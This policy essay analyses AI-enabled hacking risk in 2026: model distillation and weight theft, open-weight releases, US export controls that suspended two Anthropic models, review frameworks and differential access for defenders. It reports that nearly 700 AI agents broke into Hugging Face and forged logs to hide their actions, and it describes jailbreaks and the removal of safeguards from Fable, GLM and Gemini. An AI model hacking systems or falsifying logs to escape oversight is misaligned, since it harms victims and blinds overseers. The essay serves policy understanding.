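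In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create Kimi K3, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is in a good position to know because it has the account records, but outsiders can't check them.

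The dates suggest that Fable itself contributed little to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable's answers could have improved Kimi K3 in its last weeks of training, but most of the work on a model of that size would have been finished before Fable's release. Answers from older Claude models could have had more effect.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the joint test supports the accusation that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so training on Claude's answers would have taught it a lot about programming but little about exploits. The American models scored much better because the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, which no customer could do.

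Kimi K3's poor exploit scores are weak evidence that Moonshot copied Claude, because Moonshot may simply not have trained the model much on exploits. By October a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 90.5% on Moonshot's internal hacking test before the company deliberately weakened it. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot found that the ability came partly from security material in its own training data, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

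Criminal gangs are unlikely to distill a leading model themselves, because training even a copy takes expertise and a lot of computing power. They benefit when a company distills one and publishes the result. If The Decoder is right about how filters affect copies, a closed model's safeguards also keep some hacking ability out of the open models that learn from it. But programming and hacking overlap so much that hacking ability is much easier to add to a copy that already programs well.

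### Theft

Theft would eliminate the lag, because the thief would have the leading model itself, without filters. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described five security levels for weights according to the attacker each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second opportunistic professional hackers, and the third criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hacking services, and the fifth their top-priority operations. RAND thought no company could reach the fifth level without government help.

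Companies reveal little about their defences, partly because the details would help thieves. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures should stop most attackers, but it did not count on them to stop the most sophisticated state hackers or insiders. The remaining attackers, in RAND's top two levels, have the most reason to want the weights. The Zero Energy results suggest that AI also increases the number of capable intruders.

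Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Copying 1.4 terabytes over an office connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take 13 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. The limit works because the weights are large and nobody routinely needs to send them out. It protects less against an employee who can enter the building and copy a drive.

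Insiders have caused the best-known losses so far. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. He had not taken model weights. The LLaMA case suggests that trusted access is much riskier when partners receive the weights than when they use the model on the developer's servers, because one careless or dishonest partner can put the weights permanently beyond the developer's control.

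A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret. Criminals would get the model only if it then leaked, as EternalBlue did from the NSA, or if an insider sold it, as Peter Williams sold exploit components. Open release is therefore the most likely way for criminals to get a capable model to run privately. Theft is less likely, but it would give them a much better model, and the developer might not find out.

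### Making a release less dangerous

Moonshot tried to solve the problem by removing security material and vulnerability-finding tasks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, while keeping the general programming material. The model's score on the hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

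The reduction was small, because the filtered version kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered version had gained over its predecessor. Moonshot's standard is also lenient, because it uses the absolute frontier, which includes closed models whose full abilities a criminal can't easily use. A more useful standard would compare a new release with the best open model, since attackers already have that.

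Leaving dangerous material out of training data may work better in fields other than hacking. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and AISI reported in 2025 that they had trained small models without texts on dangerous biology. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, though a user could supply the missing facts in a request. Knowledge of hacking is harder to leave out because it overlaps with the knowledge of software needed for programming. An agent with internet access can also look up published flaws.

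Other researchers have tried to train models so that attempts to restore a removed ability fail. One team reported success in 2024, but another soon showed that modest changes in how an attacker retrains the model could defeat such protection. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could reduce the risk considerably, especially when combined.

Testing before release shows a developer how dangerous a model is while the developer can still change its plans. AISI and CAISI published their test results for Kimi K3 four days before the date on which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped any attack work. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and neither institute had the power to prevent it. The institutes' judgement that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models may have made the release easier to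 defend.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime it gave vetted security partners access and had them evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Fasano and colleagues got around it. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, unless others who run the model install something similar. Mistral, a French developer, has published a small classifier called Shieldstral that a company could use to screen its customers' requests to an open-weight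 model, but a criminal running the model privately would leave it out.

Two weeks is short compared with the open model's existing lag of four to seven months, and a handful of partners can't fix the world's software in that time. But the delay did Z.ai little harm, and it set a precedent in an industry where developers had often published weights on the day they announced a model. A longer delay would help more, but the developer would lose more customers.

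### The case for openness

Defenders are among those who lose most when companies restrict their models. Z.ai argues that advanced security tools should be available to small teams and open-source developers, not only to organisations approved by a few closed-model companies. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a security company, used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find holes in the live networks of government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. Companies with a lot of software to check may also care more about price than about a slightly higher benchmark score.

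An open model also can't be withdrawn from its users, whereas all of Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its models after the American order of June 2026. AISI counts this dependability among the benefits of open weights, and its researchers use open-weight models for some safety work.

The strongest example for defenders of openness is an attack by closed models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. OpenAI and security researchers disclosed that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the site in July 2026 and forged logs to hide what they had done. A Reuters report in The Korea Times calls the agents "rogue", meaning that they acted on their own and not for a criminal. Hugging Face eventually repelled them, and The Next Web reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help. A victim that runs a model on its own machines doesn't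 have to send evidence about the attack to an outside company, wait for approval or worry that a filter will mistake its analysis of malicious code for an attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. He says that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics within a week, and that companies shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. The Hugging Face case fits both views, because an open model helped the company in an emergency, but the company employs some of the world's most experienced users of open models. A hospital with two IT staff could download GLM-5.2 just as easily but would have no one to run it.

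Joshua Saxe draws the opposite conclusion from the same model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that criminals could use a private model throughout an attack, managing teams of agents that no company can observe, and that this matters more than a stronger model they can't get. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI that most ideas for governing AI assume a few companies run the powerful models and can be made to control access to them. He argues that this assumption no longer holds after a release like Kimi K3, but he also expects such releases to bring wide-ranging benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

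Evidence from real attacks so far only partly supports Saxe's view. Most of the criminals investigators have caught were using commercial models, but criminals who use those models are also the easiest to catch. Closed models aren't secure either. According to The Next Web, the safety nonprofit Far.ai got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A criminal who can easily jailbreak a strong closed model gains less from a weaker open one. Closed models still have an advantage, because their developers can fix such weaknesses afterwards.

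Much of the disagreement depends on which release is in question. Once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, another of the same ability gives attackers almost nothing new, but it still lowers prices and gives defenders more choice. The first open model at a new level of ability changes what attackers can do, and its developer has to decide whether to release it when the least evidence is available. A developer that waits too long leaves defenders without the model for some months, but can still publish it later. Z.ai could not take GLM-5.3 back when Anthropic showed, a month after its release, how easily its refusals could be removed.

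## Government limits on who may use a model

A developer can still switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models, and customers around the world lost access to them for 18 days. No government had used export controls this way before.

### Eighteen days in June

Until then, American oversight of new models had depended on agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, since 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, but it had no permanent legal standing.

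On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that kept to this approach. He told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

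Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Legally this was a licence requirement, so Anthropic needed the department's permission to serve foreigners again. The company could not check nationality quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

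On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Fable remained unavailable (Gold, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). The government cleared Mythos 5 first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense only because the government knew exactly who would be using it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and the public regained access to Fable the same day.

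### Why the government acted

The department cited national security as its reason and, according to Anthropic, gave no details. Nearly all other claims about its motives come from people with a stake in the dispute.

Several accounts agree that the Amazon report on Fable's filters prompted the order. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* dates the warning to 12 June, the day of the order.

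The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later added a filter against the technique, so there was something to fix, but this does not show that the gap was dangerous.

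*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible trigger for the order. Officials reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Such a fear would explain why the order singled out foreigners, since the Amazon technique would have worked just as well for an American, but the report relies on one anonymous source, which is weak evidence.

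### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. The department usually does this by publishing rules. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

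Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is the department's power under the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

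The letter could cover people in the United States because of an older doctrine called the "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled technical information to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law treats that as an export to Canada.

Commerce had not previously applied these controls to customers of an online service. Someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no source code or technology changed hands, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the department's powers to this kind of use. Critics argue that Congress wouldn't need the bill if the department already had those powers. The bill is some evidence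 for their view, but legislators also pass laws to remove doubt.

The department's better argument is that a model's answers might count as exports. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include attack code that Fable wrote for a customer abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis, finds the department's authority plausible for that reason. But this argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Fable's filters couldn't block those answers, which Anthropic disputed. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend in law. It would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the filters.

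The military-intelligence rule is also an awkward fit, because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints and inspectors can track them by serial number. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and gave up most of its restrictions by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software. That precedent applies better to open-weight models than to Fable, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights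 of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

### Nationality as the dividing line

The letter divided users into Americans and everyone else. That division suits espionage, because most spies the US government worries about work for foreign governments, but it suits crime much less well. In 2025 Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, pleaded guilty to hacking and extorting PowerSchool, whose software holds the records of tens of millions of schoolchildren. An order that restricted only foreigners would have left someone like him with full access.

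Many of the attackers caught using AI appear to be foreign, including the Russian-speaking Aur0ra gang, but so are many honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a company's 100,000 users are attackers, and that 90% of attackers and 75% of everyone else are foreign. A ban on foreigners would stop 90 attackers and about 75,000 honest people, while the filter imagined earlier would stop 99 attackers and 999 honest people. Nationality could separate attackers from legitimate customers well only if few legitimate customers were foreign.

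Attackers can also evade the ban by renting or stealing an American's account, whereas honest users, such as the security staff of a Toronto hospital, would have to obey it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Checking passports would make evasion harder, but it would reveal much less about a customer's purpose than the proof of security work that companies already ask for in their trusted-access programmes.

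The line between foreigners and Americans may reflect the limits of export law, which gives the Commerce Department power over transfers to foreigners but none over Americans at home. So an official who wanted to act that evening had no way to restrict both groups.

One part of the 2 June order is better suited to dealing with criminals. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those laws apply to Americans as well as foreigners, but prosecutors can use them only after an attack, and only when the police can identify and arrest someone.

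### What the order cost defenders

Security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The think tank CEPA agrees that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders, and points out that customers had no warning or transition period. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all, and adds that the government bypassed the voluntary scheme it had chosen ten days earlier.

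None of these critics measured the harm, which probably varied between groups of users. Fable already passed risky security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, so the general public lost a better programming assistant but little hacking ability. The few defenders with access to Mythos lost much more. This routing also weakens the government's case, because attackers stood to gain little from Fable as long as its filters worked. The case therefore depended on whether the filters had failed, and by how much.

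Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. One is to restrict a model only if it lets an attacker do something that other available models don't. Anthropic defended itself on this ground when it pointed to other models that could find the same flaws. The other is to restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. This second approach is easier to administer because it doesn't require up-to-date knowledge of every rival model. Its defenders also argue that by the time anyone proves an ability is new, it may have spread too far to recall.

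For criminals, the comparison with other models seems the better guide, because only the first model at a new level of ability changes much, as with open-weight releases. Mythos, with its filters lifted, was closer to being such a model than Fable was. Hoefer's main complaint is that officials have never published a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the government's June order to Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest models, and on 26 June that company released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This makes a grudge less likely to be the whole explanation, although the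 government gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

### Reviews before release

The White House had finished its review framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public details come from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

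Testing a nearly finished model gives officials a good idea of what the public will get. But it leaves little time to change anything, and it misses accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were running inside OpenAI's own test environment. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to disclose such incidents publicly.

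OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or confirm that it took place, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever changed a release. Taking part is voluntary, but since June every company has known what Commerce might do if it refuses. Tech Policy Press calls this a de facto licensing regime. The CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, attributes such improvisation to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law.

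The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly leaves them unrestricted once they are public. This is backwards for safety, because nobody can recall a model after its weights are published, so the review before release is the last chance to act. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models. An extension would cover American developers that publish weights but would do little about Moonshot or Z.ai, because companies volunteer largely to stay on good terms with Washington, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains.

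A second voluntary scheme followed on 29 September, when six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are mostly meant to stop models from hacking on their own initiative, so the Accord has little bearing on criminals who ask a model to hack for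 them.

### A standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes giving the testing to a new American organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The new organisation would write the tests, work with government laboratories on national security and help define which models count as frontier models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Clark reports that Hassabis would want the arrangement made formal quickly once the tests had proved reliable.

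Such a body could publish the standard that Hoefer finds missing and hire specialists whom a government department might struggle to pay. But FINRA has power over brokers because American law generally requires firms that trade for the public to join it. Until Congress passed a similar law for AI, a developer unhappy with its results could leave the body. The body may also hesitate to fail its largest members if it depends on the industry for money and expertise.

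Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something stricter two days before Commerce's letter arrived. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party for hacking and three other dangers. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political favouritism. The June order used a similar power on his company without that protection.

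### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers and does not restrict use by nationality. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts these public criteria with the classified American test. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists hacking among the risks to assess.

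These duties also cover open-weight models above the threshold, which the American framework leaves out. The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but it couldn't recall downloaded copies and would have trouble collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no business in Europe. The act makes it more likely that somebody will check a model for hacking ability before release, but it doesn't limit which customers may use that ability afterwards.

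Since 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the public. The assessments focus on chatbots' answers, especially about politics. The rules apply to services inside China and largely don't cover developers that post model weights on foreign websites for foreigners to download.

Beijing could change that by adding to its existing rules. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that a few additions would let the government control who receives a finished model and whether its weights leave the country. China already restricts exports of some algorithms, and in 2020 it added content-recommendation technology to its list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. A similar rule for weights could do more to keep strong models from criminals than any order from Washington, since most of the best open-weight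 models are Chinese.

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls can't stop a gang from renting the one server it needs to run GLM-5.3. But training a leading model takes many more chips, so a shortage might slow the companies whose open-weight models criminals download. Any delay would give defenders more time to use better models to find and fix flaws.

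It is hard to tell whether the controls have had this effect. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking shrank while the controls were in force, but it might have shrunk faster without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. The AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that a Chinese developer may have trained a strong model, released in June, on Chinese-made chips. If so, American controls will matter less as China's chips improve.

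Chip controls are also indiscriminate, because the same hardware trains translation systems and medical models. During the June shutdown, Schneider (2026) pointed out in *Emergency Pod* that American policy oddly kept Canadians from using Fable while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China.

### Countries that depend on someone else's models

Woodward and Rogoyski examine the June order from the perspective of countries without a leading AI developer. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the strongest systems, and the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Defenders in nearly every other country therefore use models that a foreign government can cut off.

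A Canadian electricity company whose security staff used Fable to review code and sort alerts would have lost it overnight on 12 June, probably with no claim under its contract. It could have switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but it would have lost some quality and spent time rebuilding its tools. Eighteen days is a long time when attackers began exploiting the PaperCut flaws within four days of their becoming public. A future order covering every leading American model would leave such a company with open-weight models that are months behind, while criminals with stolen American accounts might keep their access.

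The exemption of 26 June didn't help these defenders much either, because it restored access to Mythos for approved American organisations. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare these limits with US control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, paid for a system of its own, Galileo. Russia restored its GLONASS network and China launched BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Copying Fable would be a worse bargain, because a navigation satellite works for years and a leading model is out of date within months. A country that wanted to keep up would have to pay again for each generation.

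They recommend cheaper measures, including running models on domestic computers, sharing capacity between neighbouring countries and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. According to CEPA, European and Asian buyers are already turning to less erratic suppliers, including makers of open-weight models. China could still withhold future versions, so a reserve copy would keep working but become outdated. The shift to these suppliers would undermine Washington's own aims if it funds more models that criminals can run without filters or monitoring.

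Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access. The GPS case suggests that allies won't fully trust a promise, but an exemption written in advance would be more useful than one improvised in a crisis. In June, Commerce needed two weeks to list its trusted partners. If it had already agreed on a list with allied governments, it could have restricted everyone else that evening while foreign hospitals and power companies kept their access.

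## Giving defenders access first

Restricting a strong model delays criminals but can't keep its abilities from them for good, because open-weight models catch up within months. AISI describes the delay as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable tools.

Nobody knows in advance how long the delay will last. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Ten weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview's level on one exploit benchmark.

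### The differential access proposal

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using this time for what it called differential access. The developer decides who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Its researchers objected that developers usually asked how criminals might misuse an ability and seldom asked which defenders could use it safely. As a result, some organisations went without tools that would have protected them.

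Under the proposal, a developer first rates the model on a scale from 0 (no hacking skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state). The model's highest score in any area becomes its overall rating, so one that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who can help. It considers how much other people depend on each defender and how well each could use the tool and guard it against theft.

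| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk models, including those no better than open-weight ones | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and funding for many firms that protect power, water and similar services | Criminals can use the model too |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk models | Vetted users, in tiers | Exploit writing for vetted researchers, or a small group of major software makers trying out new tools | Vetting is slow and may favour rich defenders |
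| Deny by default | Models that could give a small criminal or terrorist group the abilities of a state | Very few users | One operator, perhaps a government, keeps the model and runs mock attacks for others | Most defenders go without |

The tiers under managed access resemble the ones OpenAI and Anthropic later adopted. Makers of operating systems and major security products would get the model with very few safeguards. Smaller security firms and vetted researchers could use it to write an exploit to prove a flaw is real, but could not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would have the ordinary safeguards.

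The researchers acknowledged several weaknesses in their plan. Attackers could still get similar abilities by using open models, stealing a closed one or building their own. The chosen defenders would become attractive targets. If a developer restricted a model too tightly, defenders could face attackers with better tools, a situation the researchers called an "offensive overhang". Water utilities, schools and clinics need help badly but often can't run a powerful security tool, so the plan would help them mainly through safer products from their suppliers.

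### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the small group of major software makers in the proposal. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) launched it with 11 partners, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In all, about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their code for flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of the new and existing partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

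Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Volunteers maintain much of this software and have made far slower progress. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, shown below as of 2 November.

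| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of all the flaws on its list. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, some because maintainers had asked for all its findings. Other maintainers had asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write fixes.

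Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix theirs. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using a public model rather than Mythos. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. Staff time probably limits repairs more than model quality does.

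Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck is the project's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) he counts only 217 fixes, because he uses Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 of the findings. He also traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 by early November, and found that attackers had used only two. He thinks this suggests the danger was exaggerated, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the programme had got them fixed before criminals learned of them.

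Garrity's evidence about false alarms is stronger. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, so its results may be unusual. Still, each false report takes time from the people who write the fixes.

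### The banks

The US government has also put large organisations first. In May 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department had been working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral. The department planned to do the same with "super-regional" banks and then with community banks.

That order makes sense if the main fear is a collapse of the financial system, because the failure of one giant bank could bring down others. It makes less sense for ordinary crime, because cheap AI attacks mostly make small victims worth attacking. A community bank with two IT staff is more exposed to these attacks than JPMorganChase, which had Mythos Preview from the start.

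### How many systems a delay protects

Suppose, for illustration, that every flaw has a patch on the first day, that owners fix half of the unpatched systems every two months, and that criminals get equal tools once open-weight models catch up. After *m* months, the share of systems still unpatched is 0.5<sup>*m*/2</sup>. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months. With a 4-month lag, 25% of systems would still be unpatched when criminals got the tools, and with a 7-month lag, about 9% would be.

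Some systems never get a fix, because the maker has gone out of business or the owner has forgotten the machine exists. If *u* is the share of systems that never get a fix, the share still open is *u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.5<sup>*m*/2</sup>.

| Assumptions | Open after 4 months | Open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can fix every system | 25% | 9% |
| A tenth of systems never get a fix | 33% | 18% |
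| A tenth never get a fix, and the patch takes two months to write | 55% | 26% |
| Half never get a fix | 63% | 54% |

Restricting access for three extra months cuts the number of systems still open to attack by nearly two-thirds if owners can fix everything, but it makes little difference if half the systems never get a fix. A longer restriction therefore helps much more with software that people still maintain.

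### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without a password. The case shows how much of their head start defenders keep in practice.

Defenders found the PHP flaws first, partly with restricted models. One of PHP's developers had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but the team couldn't agree on a fix and dealt with clearer problems first, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use this flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Researchers used tools including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red during the investigation. The PHP team then made the fix its top priority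 and released it 71 days later. The work was slow because the flaws were in basic parts of PHP, where a careless change could have broken existing websites.

The secret leaked at the end of that period. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix, and does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). On 20 October details appeared on the Hacker News forum. One of the posters, a consultant, later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026).

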